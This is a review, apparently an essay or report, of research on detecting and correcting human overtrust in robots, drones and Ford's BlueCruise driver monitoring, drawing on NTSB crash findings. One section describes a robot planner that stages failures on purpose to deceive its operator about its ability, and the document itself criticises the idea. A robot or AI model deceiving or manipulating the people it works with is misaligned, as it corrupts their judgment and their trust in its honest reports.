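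Where checking every task is impractical, it may be enough to check a random sample of the tasks in which the operator did not intervene. If an inspector checked 20 of the overtrusting operator's 90 apparent successes, they would find about seven failures on average. This would suggest that around a third of the 90 were failures. Counting the ten tasks that the operator stopped as well would lower the estimated reliability to about 60%. The inspector should be someone other than the operator, who might overlook the same failures again.

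An intervention doesn't prove that the robot would have failed either, because once the robot is stopped, no one can see whether it would have recovered. A developer could replay some interventions in simulation to find out, if the simulation is realistic enough.

### Failures the robot cannot recognise

Checking results afterwards does not help a robot recognise a failure while it is happening. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures in which the robot's activity and plans look normal, such as confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. Such failures may be common. In one of Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated data sets, 37% of failures involved the wrong object, compared with only about 1% on their real arm.

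A robot can sometimes allow for failures of a known type without recognising each one. For example, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in the San Antonio car not to slow for stationary vehicles at highway speeds. Using only the car's speed and a record of this design limitation, the software could have rated its reliability for stopped cars as very low, even without detecting the stopped Honda.

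This works only if someone has already discovered the limit. If the robot's sensors, the operator and later checks all miss a failure, it goes into the record as a success. The robot will then overestimate its reliability, and if the operator overestimates it by the same amount, the robot will detect no overtrust.

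## Experiments in which a machine detects overtrust and responds

Okamura and Yamada set their simulated drone's reliability themselves, so its software always had the correct figure. This let them test whether people who rely on a failing machine will stop when it warns them. Other researchers have built a robot that plans its actions around its operator's trust and a simulated car that changes how it speaks to the driver.

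### A drone in a thunderstorm

The drone flew along a road with checkpoints where there might be potholes. At each checkpoint, participants clicked "Auto" to have the drone's software inspect the road, or "Manual" to examine a photograph themselves. Their goal was to inspect 22 checkpoints in eight and a half minutes. They were told that manual inspection was right 75% of the time on average, and that automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with the weather.

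After a short practice, participants had six checkpoints in good weather, when the software was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened, and the software's reliability fell to 50%. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed the change. Manual inspections were right 81% of the time in good weather and 86% in the storm, so relying on the drone was better than inspecting manually until the storm began, and much worse afterward.

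The program marked each checkpoint where a person clicked Auto even though manual inspection was better. If it had also marked at least one of the previous two checkpoints, it warned the person. For example, someone in the storm who clicked Auto, then Manual, then Auto would get a warning at the third checkpoint. The warning came just after the click, so it could influence only later choices.

Okamura and Yamada call these warnings trust calibration cues, because they are meant to make people reconsider whether to rely on the system. One group saw a red warning triangle and another heard a falling tone. A third saw a speech balloon that read "This choice might not be a good idea", and a fourth saw a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. A control group got no warnings.

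Of the 194 people who took part online, 116 inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The other 78 steered the drone off the route and did not finish. The storm figures below cover checkpoints 10 to 15:

| Warning | People | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
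| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Speech balloon | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups that got warnings did significantly more inspections by hand in the storm than before it. The control group did not, although its members could see the storm, hear the thunder and read the drop on the indicator. The control group's result matters because designers often propose a constant display of reliability as the remedy for overtrust. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people saw the indicator change but didn't work out what it meant for their own choices, and that they might have worked it out in a longer experiment. Earlier experiments by other researchers found continuous displays helpful, so results from a few minutes with a simulated drone are not enough to dismiss them.

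Only the speech balloon was clearly better than no warning. In that group, 45% triggered the warning at the tenth checkpoint, but only 7% did at the fifteenth. With the cartoon drone, the share rose from 47% to 63%, so most people in that group were still relying on the drone after several warnings. Okamura and Yamada think the word "choice" helped by pointing to something the person could do differently.

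The speech balloon probably improved accuracy, although the difference between the groups was not significant. A person who does 63% of the inspections by hand, at 86% accuracy, and leaves the rest to a drone that is right half the time should get about 73% right, compared with about 58% for someone who does 22% by hand. The actual figures were 72% and 60%. With only six checkpoints per person and fewer than 30 people per group, a real difference of this size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The speech balloon group was also significantly better than the control group at telling potholes from sound road.

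### Why people kept clicking Auto

Some of the people who kept using the drone may have been in a hurry. Okamura and Yamada expected participants to take ten seconds to reach each checkpoint, then ten seconds for an automatic inspection or 15 for a manual one. At that pace, someone who always made the more accurate choice, with six automatic inspections and then 16 manual ones, would need 520 seconds, but the limit was 510. Using the drone for a few of the last 16 inspections was a sensible way to finish in time, even for someone who didn't trust it.

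Okamura and Yamada reply that time pressure cannot have mattered much, because people who got warnings switched to manual inspection even though it was slower. That is a fair point about those people, but when there are only two buttons, a message that calls one choice a bad idea is close to an instruction to press the other. Participants may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone. The experiment measured clicks rather than beliefs, so it shows that a warning can reduce reliance but not that it improves the calibration of trust.

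The experiment also tested the response to overtrust more than the detection of it. In the storm, the program only had to count clicks on Auto, because the experimenters had already given it the drone's reliability and the assumption that people would do better. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a working system could calculate its reliability from models of its sensors and learn its operator's success rate from practice sessions.

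They also propose a way to allow for operators who have other things to do. The program would multiply the operator's success rate by a factor that reflects how much they want to do the task by hand. With a factor of 0.5, the 86% in the storm would count as 43%, which is below the drone's 50%, so the program would give no warning. This is reasonable if the other work is worth more than a few potholes. It would be a bad rule in a partly automated car, because it would silence the warning for a driver who would rather use a phone.

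*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, a follow-up with 70 people, found that a simple cue helped with both overtrust and under-trust in the same inspection task. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) reports that the method also worked in a third experiment, in which people navigated a partly autonomous drone in real time. Continuous steering is closer to driving than separate inspections are, but all three experiments took place online in a simulator, where mistakes had no real consequences.

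### Predicting whether a warning will help

The drone's program warned people only after they had made mistakes. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) tried to act before a person chose whether to hand the next task to the machine. Their neural network predicts how likely the person is to hand it over if they see a cue and if they don't. The method then compares both predictions with the machine's chance of success.

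In one case, the machine had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 34.9% chance that the person would use it without a cue and a 65.7% chance with one. The cue would reduce the gap between the machine's chance of success and the person's chance of using it from about 50 percentage points to 20, so the program showed it, and the person correctly chose the machine. The same calculation can identify a cue that would discourage someone from relying on a machine that is likely to fail.

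The task was to read 60 CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. An AI system read some styles of image well and others badly, and was right about half the time overall. The cue was the AI's confidence in its reading. Fukuchi and Yamada trained their network on the choices of 151 people who had seen cues at random, and it predicted up to about 82% of choices correctly. They then tested the method on 52 new people.

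When cues appeared at random, people made worse choices as the number of cues fell, but fewer cues made little difference when the program chose when to give them. This is encouraging, although the people who received random cues had supplied the training data and were not recruited and randomly assigned at the same time as the others.

The method also missed some obvious overreliance. One participant gave the AI three images in a row that it misread, and got no warning because the researchers had set the program to show cues for only about 20% of images. By the fifth image the participant had stopped using the AI, but the network still predicted about a 96% chance that they would use it. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned to associate blue backgrounds with reliance, and gave too little weight to what the participant had just seen.

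A more basic problem is that matching reliance to the machine's chance of success ignores how well the person would do alone. Suppose a machine succeeds at 60% of tasks and a person at 84%, which is about how accurate Fukuchi and Yamada's participants were on the images they read themselves. Under this method, the person would ideally hand over 60% of the tasks, and about 70% of the results would be correct. If the person kept every task, 84% would be correct. This mattered little in the CAPTCHA experiment, because the AI's chance of success on any one image was usually close to zero or 100%. Fukuchi and Yamada accept that the method needs to account for human ability.

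One advance over the drone experiment is that the program itself estimated how reliable the AI was on each image, so the experimenters did not need to tell it. It based the estimate on the AI's confidence, after learning from earlier images how often answers at a given level of confidence were correct.

### A robot that plans around trust

A robot can also influence trust through the order of its actions. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had a robot arm and a person clear a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or stepped in and moved the object themselves.

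The robot's software planned using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when some relevant information cannot be observed. The hidden variable was the person's trust, which the software re-estimated after every object. It then chose the next object to maximise the score for the whole table, taking into account how each move would affect the person's trust and therefore their later actions.

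The score depended on the object and on who moved it. If the person expects the robot to succeed with probability *p*, letting it move the glass earns 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, and stepping in earns none. Letting the robot move the glass is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 75%. For the can, the threshold is 67%. Failing with a bottle loses no points, so a person can leave the robot alone whatever they believe.

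Real people do not follow such a rule exactly. The planner's formula makes them more likely to leave the robot alone as the expected score rises, and gives these probabilities for a person who thinks the robot has a 50% or a 90% chance of success:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Leaves it to the robot, expecting 50% success | Leaves it to the robot, expecting 90% success |
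|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 27% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 5% | 86% |

Someone who lets the robot take a bottle is only slightly more likely to have high expectations than low ones, but someone who lets it take the glass is about 18 times as likely to expect a 90% success rate as a 50% one. Only risky tasks reveal overtrust, and those are the tasks where it is most dangerous for a robot to wait and see what its operator does. Cars have the same problem, since a driver's reliance on the car on an empty, straight road reveals very little about what the driver would do near a stopped vehicle.

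Chen and colleagues tested the planner on 201 people online, who watched videos of the robot, and on 20 people with a real arm. Half worked with the planner and half with a robot that did not account for trust and reached for the glass first. The planner moved the bottles first and the glass last, after people had seen several successes. People working with the planner stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online, and 71% less often with the real arm, than people working with the other robot. Their teams also scored significantly more.

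The robot never failed in either experiment, so everyone who stepped in trusted it too little, and the planner helped by raising their trust. The results are good evidence that a robot can reduce unnecessary interventions by starting with easy tasks, but not that it can correct overtrust. A robot that used the same order but broke nine glasses out of ten would have discouraged its operators from stepping in just before they needed to, unless its planner took those failures into account.

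### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues next assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time and that its planner had this failure rate. Leaving the glass to the robot would now lose 7.8 points on average, so the best outcome was for the person to step in. They also gave the robot the option of failing deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from one point to 0.3.

The planner had the robot reach for the can first, as a test. A person's response to the can reveals much more about their trust than their response to a bottle, and the penalty for dropping the can is less than half that for dropping the glass. If the person stepped in, the planner inferred that their trust was already low and had the robot go on to the glass. If the person left the robot alone, the planner inferred that their trust was high and had the robot fail at all three bottles on purpose, so that the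 person would probably step in when it reached for the glass.

Failing at three bottles lowers the score by at most 0.9 points, while an unattended attempt on the glass lowers it by 7.8 on average. Failing is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to step in. At the original reward of one point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

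Chen and colleagues tested this policy only in simulation, running it 10,000 times with a model of human behaviour fitted to data from 222 people. Some of them had watched videos of the robot failing, which gave the model data on how failures affect trust. But the model predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust. It is unknown whether real people would step in to save the glass after the robot dropped three bottles.

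In the simulation, the policy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to keep trust as high as possible. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and both scores are worse than the zero the person would have earned by clearing the whole table alone. The planner had no option to leave the glass where it was. A robot that cleared the bottles and the can without mistakes, then left the glass to the person, would have scored up to 2.9. The simulation therefore supports the conclusion that maximising trust can be a mistake when a robot is unreliable, but it does not show that failing on purpose is a good way to reduce overtrust.

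### A car that changes how it speaks

Azevedo-Sa (2020) reports on software for an automated car that estimates the driver's trust from their behaviour and checks whether it matches what the car can do. The car speaks encouragingly to drivers who trust it too little and warns those who trust it too much. In tests, trust moved in the intended direction in both cases, and the average time that drivers spent with miscalibrated trust fell by about 40%.

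Of the systems in these experiments, this one comes closest to detecting overtrust as it happens and correcting it. A driver who would have spent ten minutes of a trip overtrusting the car might spend six. The danger also depends on how far the driver's trust exceeded the car's reliability during those six minutes and whether the driver was ready to take over when it mattered, and the length of time doesn't show either.

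Azevedo-Sa designed the method for SAE Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and let the driver do other things until the car signals them to take over. Looking away from the road is correct use of such a car but a mistake in a car with partial driving automation, so software must treat a driver's glances differently in the two.

Changing what drivers think of a car may not change what they do. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes an experiment with 42 people, some of whom the researchers first led to overtrust an automated driving system and others to undertrust it. The system was then right 70%, 80% or 95% of the time. People's stated trust quickly adjusted to its performance, but their behaviour still reflected their initial expectations. A car that relied on drivers' answers to detect overtrust would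 therefore have stopped detecting it too early.

### Warnings, stated limits and refusals

A warning leaves the decision to the operator and takes only a few seconds of attention, so it is a good choice when the machine is not sure that anything is wrong. But the operator can ignore it, as many people did with the cartoon drone. The operator also can't tell from a vague warning when it would be safe to rely on the machine again.

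Stating limits in advance is more specific. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an experiment with a mobile construction robot, describes openness about limits and confidence scores as "trust dampening", which is meant to prevent overtrust. For example, a car could tell the driver that above 65 mph it will not slow for stopped vehicles. This would lower trust only where it is too high.

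Evidence that people act on such statements is limited. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had people play a guessing game with a small humanoid robot, which at one point explained its weaknesses and how it processed information. They report significant changes in trust only later, when the robot turned against its partner and then apologised. They had usable data from only 14 people, and everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the explanation.

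Showing people a failure seems to work better than telling them about it, as Bahner and colleagues found with missed alarms in their simulated plant. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that new owners routinely have structured first sessions in which they experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. They also point out that the people who most need correcting may be those who have come to overtrust a robot after many uneventful uses, and experiments that last one session don't include such people. The effect of a demonstration in the first week may have worn off by the time this overtrust develops.

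An operator who always uses automation gets no practice, and neither the operator nor the machine can tell how well the operator would do without it. Occasionally requiring manual work provides that information and counters complacency, but loses some of the automation's benefit. For the drone in good weather, each manual inspection would lower the chance of a correct result by about nine percentage points and take five seconds longer.

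Refusing to continue is the only response the operator cannot ignore, and it doesn't require an estimate of trust. When a machine can confidently predict that it will do worse than its operator, it often has no good reason to make one. If the drone's software had switched off automatic inspection in the storm, everyone would have worked at about 86% accuracy, compared with 72% for people who saw the speech balloon, although fewer would have finished in time. The table-clearing robot could have avoided its problem by leaving the glass to the person.

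Refusal works only if the operator is ready to take over. A robot can leave a wine glass on the table until someone picks it up, but a car at 70 mph can't hand control to a sleeping driver. A machine that refuses too readily will also annoy people and give them a reason to work around the restriction or stop using the machine.

### False alarms and overcorrection

The drone experiment gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a warning system can give and still improve accuracy. When a person obeys a correct warning in the storm, the chance of a correct inspection rises from 50% to 86%, a gain of 36 percentage points. When they obey a mistaken warning in good weather, it falls from 90% to 81%, a loss of nine points. If people always obeyed, warnings would improve accuracy overall as long as more than one in five was correct.

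But people stop obeying warnings that turn out to be wrong. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) tested this in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, using an online search game. In each of ten rounds, players decided whether to accept a robot's findings before seeing whether those findings would gain or lose points. In one version the robot always gained points. After the third round it began warning that it would be unable to identify targets accurately in the next round, and the number of players who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. In another version the robot always lost points. It apologised and promised to do better, and the number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18.

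Both messages moved people away from the correct decision, and players ignored them after about two rounds. These results are preliminary and lack statistical tests, but they illustrate a serious risk. A message can change reliance whether or not it is true, so a robot that misjudges its own reliability could make its operator's trust less accurate. The operator may also have stopped paying attention to the robot's messages by the time it gives an accurate warning.

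Perkins and colleagues also argue that a robot should sometimes not try to change an operator's trust. An angry or frustrated operator may stop using a reliable robot, which looks like under-trust. Encouraging messages would then add to the frustration without addressing its cause.

A machine that warns too often may damage trust less than one that warns too rarely. *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) found in a driving simulation that missed obstacles harmed trust in an automated driving system more than false alarms did, especially on risky roads. However, this was trust in the car's driving, and a driver could keep trusting the car while learning to ignore its alarms.

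An effective warning can also cause the opposite of complacency, in which a person stops using a machine and so does not find out that it has recovered. In the drone experiment, participants saw the software's result only when they clicked Auto, so anyone who switched to manual inspection in the storm could no longer see how well the drone was doing. If the weather had cleared, they would have had to rely on the indicator, which the control group had seemed to disregard.

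Trust may recover slowly even in people who keep watching. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model of trust in a delivery robot, a person with low trust would need to see about five successes on average to return to high trust. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that the higher a person's trust, the more of it they lose when the robot fails. One demonstrated failure could therefore lower an overtrusting operator's trust well below the right level.

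People also differ in how they react. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan and Ayoub, 2023) used a driving simulator experiment with false alarms and misses to sort drivers into "believers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". These groups come from a statistical analysis of one set of drivers and may not fit others. But if such differences are common, a warning strong enough to make a believer rely less on the car could persuade a disbeliever to stop relying on it altogether. A system that cannot tell them apart should probably start with a milder warning. It could then check whether reliance has changed before doing anything more forceful.

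### The objection to deliberate failure

Chen and colleagues' planner assumes that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. The policy depends on this assumption, because a person who knew that the robot had dropped the bottles on purpose would learn nothing about its ability to hold a glass.

Staging failures also gives the person false information. The robot handles bottles well but has trouble with glasses. Three staged failures would teach the person to undertrust it with bottles, in the hope that they would also trust it less with the glass. The planner counts this as a success because it represents trust as one number. In Lee and See's terms, the person's trust would still lack specificity, and they might keep moving bottles that the robot could move without help.

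A defender could reply that the person shares the robot's goal, that a sealed bottle survives a fall, and that most people would rather pick up three bottles than sweep up broken glass. This argument is reasonable when no honest method would achieve the same result. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm could not speak, but a robot can also communicate through motion that expresses incapability, as Pagliarani and colleagues mention. The arm could show its true limitation without putting anything at risk by reaching for the glass, visibly struggling to position its gripper, and withdrawing.

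Finding out that the failures were staged could also do lasting damage to an operator's trust. When the robot in Jelínek and Fischer's game turned against its partner, people's moral trust in it fell significantly, but their trust in its performance did not. Betraying a teammate in a game differs from dropping a bottle to protect a glass, but an operator who found out might still conclude that the robot was manipulative rather than clumsy, and then doubt its honest warnings as well.

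Consent would remove much of the objection. An operator could agree in advance to occasional staged failures without knowing when they will happen, as employees do with fire drills. The staged failures would have to resemble the robot's real ones, so that the operator learned something true about the robot. They would also have to be harmless if missed, and the robot would need to reveal each one afterwards. Even then, an operator who knows that some failures are drills may mistake a real one for a drill and wait for it to end.

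## Driver monitoring in cars on the road

Cars on the road use a driver monitoring system to check whether the driver is holding the wheel or watching the road, and warn the driver if not. They do not estimate how much the driver trusts them. Driver monitoring is the most widely used attempt to notice overreliance. By the fall of 2026, drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with Ford's BlueCruise alone (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*).

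### Sensing hands and eyes

The older method measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the software treats the driver's hands as off the wheel. In the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first warning comes after 15 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 1,500 feet in that time.

A hand that rests on the wheel without turning it produces almost no torque. This may be why about half of the warnings in the IIHS's Tesla trial went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel. A weight fixed to one side of the wheel produces torque even when nobody is holding the wheel. A torque sensor also can't detect where the driver is looking. In 2017, the NTSB asked carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method. By March 2026, it had rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

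A camera checks the driver's attention more directly. Ford puts one on top of the steering column, and software uses the driver's eyes and head to work out where they are looking. It sorts the gaze into zones such as the windshield, the instruments and the central screen, and counts the driver as attentive only when they look at the windshield. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning, with a chime unless they are looking at the instruments. If they still don't look up, the warnings grow more urgent and the car eventually brakes.

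The camera can miss a driver who faces the road but takes in little, like the people who searched circuit boards after a robot had searched them. Ford did not design the camera to detect drowsiness or impairment either. A separate Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it cannot help while BlueCruise is steering.

### Whether gaze reveals trust

Researchers have tested whether a camera could also measure trust. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) gave 35 people a visually demanding task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. People who reported more trust in the automation tended to check on it less often. Those whose trust rose during the session also checked less over time.

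Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, combined gaze tracking with a measure of skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Drivers who reported more trust watched the road less and had lower skin conductance. Together, the two measures predicted reported trust better than either alone. Sweating also depends on temperature and on worries unrelated to the car, so the combination may work less well on an ordinary commute.

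A car might also measure a driver's trust from brain signals. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a paper on defining and measuring drivers' trust, lists two such signals, the brain's electrical activity and changes in its blood oxygen. Measuring either usually requires sensors on the head, which few drivers would wear. Many ways of measuring trust lack objectivity, reliability and validity, according to the paper, though it doesn't rate these two.

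Another experiment shows how easily gaze can mislead. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) compared three simulator conditions that gave drivers different levels of situational awareness. Drivers reported more trust in two of them than in the control condition. The share of time they spent watching the road also differed between conditions, but how often they switched between looking at the road and elsewhere did not. Hergeth and colleagues found a measure similar to this second one useful.

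*Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020) treats drivers' gaze as a sign of trust because drivers on real roads became deeply absorbed in other tasks, especially writing. But the drivers reported trusting the lane-keeping system less as the tasks became more complicated. People have to look at what they are writing however much they trust the car, so where the drivers looked may have depended on the task rather than their trust.

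When the road became more challenging, drivers in the same test trusted the system less and paid less attention to the other task. A change like this may be more informative than the total time spent looking away. If a driver's glances stay the same when the car enters conditions it handles badly, their trust may have poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense, or they may not have noticed that conditions changed.

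Gaze is probably harder to interpret as a sign of trust under partial automation. Hergeth and colleagues' participants were free to look away, so how often they checked the road could reflect their trust. A BlueCruise driver gets a warning for looking away, so a driver who watches the road may distrust the car or may only want to avoid the warning.

All of these studies also compared gaze with what drivers said about their trust, and none compared it with the car's reliability.

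### Inattention without overtrust

A warning that the driver has looked away is evidence of inattention, which is different from overtrust:

| Driver | Overtrusts the car? | Would the camera prompt a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a phone in their lap, believing the car will stop for anything | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a phone in their lap, knowing the car may miss a stopped vehicle | No | Yes |
| Watches a stopped vehicle, wrongly expecting the car to brake for it | Yes | No |
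| Faces the road while thinking about work | Possibly | No |

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave a personal example of the second kind of risk. She uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids its lane centering "because I know my own limitations: I will get distracted". A driver who has the same doubts about their own attention but none about the car could still end up reading a phone.

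The distinction makes little difference in the moment for a driver who is looking at a phone, because "look up" is the right message either way. It matters for a driver who is already looking at the road and needs to know that the car will not brake.

Inattention can also lead to overtrust in a car, as in the simulated cockpit, because the driver sees less of how the system behaves. A monitor that keeps drivers watching may therefore help them calibrate their trust over time, although none of the studies above tested this.

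### Why Ford's timer kept resetting

In the San Antonio crash, the driver monitoring software recorded where the driver was looking for the last five seconds. It counted how long he had looked away and started again from zero whenever it detected his gaze on the road for at least 0.2 seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Timer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen, 1.4 seconds | At least 1.4 seconds |
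| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen, 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen, 1.0 second | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 seconds | 0 |

He looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, but the timer never came near its limit, and the software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car devices, so a stricter limit on single glances might not have detected the pattern either.

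Even a driver who looked away for just under five seconds, glanced up for a fifth of a second and repeated this for the whole trip would not set off the timer's warning. This driver would be watching the road less than 4% of the time.

### Applying Euro NCAP's rule

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a stricter standard for driver monitoring. A car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A driver who kept up the San Antonio pattern would reach the ten-second limit after about 12 seconds. A driver could still avoid a warning by repeatedly looking away for just under three seconds and then watching the road for two, which would mean looking away almost 60% of the time.

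The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact, which is well over Euro NCAP's limit but seems too high for that period. The estimate adds the last four seconds of looking away to five or eight seconds for each of the two earlier warnings. The first warning came 29 seconds before impact, so the glance that triggered it began 34 to 37 seconds before impact, mostly outside the 30-second period. Excluding that part leaves 10 to 13 seconds, plus any glances the car did not record.

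That is still enough to reach the limit, but the timing of a new warning depends on what he did between the two warnings he received. If he never watched the road for two seconds at a stretch, the count would have reached ten by the second warning at the latest, eight seconds before impact. If he watched it for that long even once, the count would have restarted, and the new warning might have come in the last few seconds or not at all.

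Euro NCAP's three-second limit is easier to apply. The glance that set off the second warning began 13 to 16 seconds before impact, so a warning after three seconds would have come two to five seconds sooner than the one the driver got.

An earlier warning might not have prevented the crash. The car covered about 880 feet in the eight seconds after the actual warning, roughly twice the distance an alert driver would have needed to stop. The driver evidently looked up, because the warning would otherwise have escalated, but he soon went back to the screen. He later told Ford that he didn't recall any alerts. A warning that continued until he had watched the road for two full seconds would have given him a better chance of noticing the Honda.

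### A phone on top of the steering wheel

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. The software recorded the driver as looking at the windshield for the last five seconds, though she was probably looking at a phone. In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the camera could make this mistake. They sat a man in a parked Mustang Mach-E at a Ford facility, matched his position to the driver's in the crash photograph, and had him look at a phone and at markers around the windshield. The software classified his gaze as follows:

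| Where he looked | No phone | Phone upright | Phone sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Bottom edge of the windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments, or alternating with windshield |

The software distinguished the windshield from the area just below it fairly well. But the camera on the steering column cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windshield. A phone there is in the same direction as the road, so the software could not detect that the man was looking at something much nearer.

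The test used one man in one parked car, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. He was also three inches taller than the driver in the crash, so his position may not have matched hers. The test shows that she could have been reading the phone without getting a warning, but it does not prove that she was.

Euro NCAP requires cars to detect phone use, which Ford's system could not do. But according to the NTSB's summary, the phone positions Euro NCAP specifies on the wheel are to the left and right of the top, and below the driver's view through the windshield. A system that meets the requirement might still miss a phone at the very top, in line with the road. The NTSB recommends more broadly that systems be able to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at any object in front of it.

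### The same limit on every road

Ford's five-second limit also does not depend on how well the car can handle the conditions. In the Philadelphia work zone, the lanes were narrower and the speed limit lower, but BlueCruise did not require any more attention from the driver. The limit did not change above 65 mph either, although a car at 75 mph covers 550 feet in five seconds and Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at those speeds.

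When the car is less reliable, a better system could shorten the time the driver is allowed to look away. The car already measures its speed and has a map of the road, so it could apply the shorter limit at night, in work zones or above 65 mph without estimating the driver's trust. This would give an overtrusting driver less time to look away where a mistake is most dangerous, though it would not detect the overtrust.

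Ford similarly restricts hands-free driving, which BlueCruise allows only on certain mapped highways. The system refuses hands-free driving elsewhere, so the restriction does not depend on drivers knowing where the system works. The hands-required version has no such restriction and operates at up to 113 mph.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Drivers usually respond to a warning quickly. Earlier on the San Antonio trip, BlueCruise twice warned the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times the sensor detected him steering within two seconds. It is harder to tell whether warnings make drivers more attentive afterwards.

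In the IIHS's Tesla trial, drivers learned to answer reminders faster while looking away more, which suggests that reminders may not keep drivers attentive. Homendy summarizes the research as showing that drivers learn the sequence of warnings and find times when they can do other things.

But everyone in the trial got the warnings, so it cannot show whether the drivers would have looked away even more without them. The Volvo trial cannot isolate the effect of its more insistent warnings either, because its groups also differed in other ways.

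Lockouts are a stronger penalty, but there is less evidence about them. In the Tesla trial, a lockout meant losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the penalty evidently doesn't deter everyone. The other 13 drivers had four lockouts between them. They may have been careful to avoid the penalty, or may have responded to reminders before it became likely.

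If the driver ignores every warning, BlueCruise's last resort is to slow the car to about 6 mph, or to stop it if the system cannot detect the lane lines. This protects a driver who has fallen asleep from hitting something at full speed, but on a highway at night it also creates a hazard much like the stopped Honda.

Ford may already have some of the data needed for a better study. One of its programs records each change in a driver's gaze or warning status in a random sample of cars with monitoring cameras. A carmaker could randomly assign a stricter timer to half of such a sample and compare the two groups over several months. It would need to measure glances directly, because the number of warnings would also fall if drivers merely learned to avoid them.

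Another option is to make the automation less smooth. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that share the steering with the driver and center the car less precisely in the lane. The driver can feel the imperfection, which discourages overreliance. Unlike a chime, this gives drivers evidence about how the car performs, so it could correct their trust as well as their attention. But it works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel, and good steering in a lane is weak evidence that the car will brake for a stopped vehicle.

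Telling drivers about a system's limits is not enough by itself. Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, reports that Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chairman, is concerned that carmakers explain the trouble with stationary objects only in manuals that many people don't read in full. Even reading the manual may not help for long. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people read about adaptive cruise control and then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, and their understanding of the system no longer included limitations they had never encountered.

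### What regulators require

European rules are stricter than American ones. The main requirements in the NTSB's report are:

| Source | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Gaze monitoring and distraction warnings, in manual driving and partial automation | Law for new models since 2024 and for all new vehicles since July 2026 |
| Euro NCAP | Long glances, repeated short glances and phone use | Voluntary, but necessary for a top safety rating |
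| US government | No performance standard for driver monitoring | NHTSA is doing research |
| IIHS | Accuracy of eye and head tracking, detection of a phone-shaped object, resistance to tricks such as a weight on the wheel | Voluntary ratings since 2024 |

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, also requires driver assistance systems in countries that apply it to monitor drivers' engagement. China published a draft mandatory standard for such systems in September 2025.

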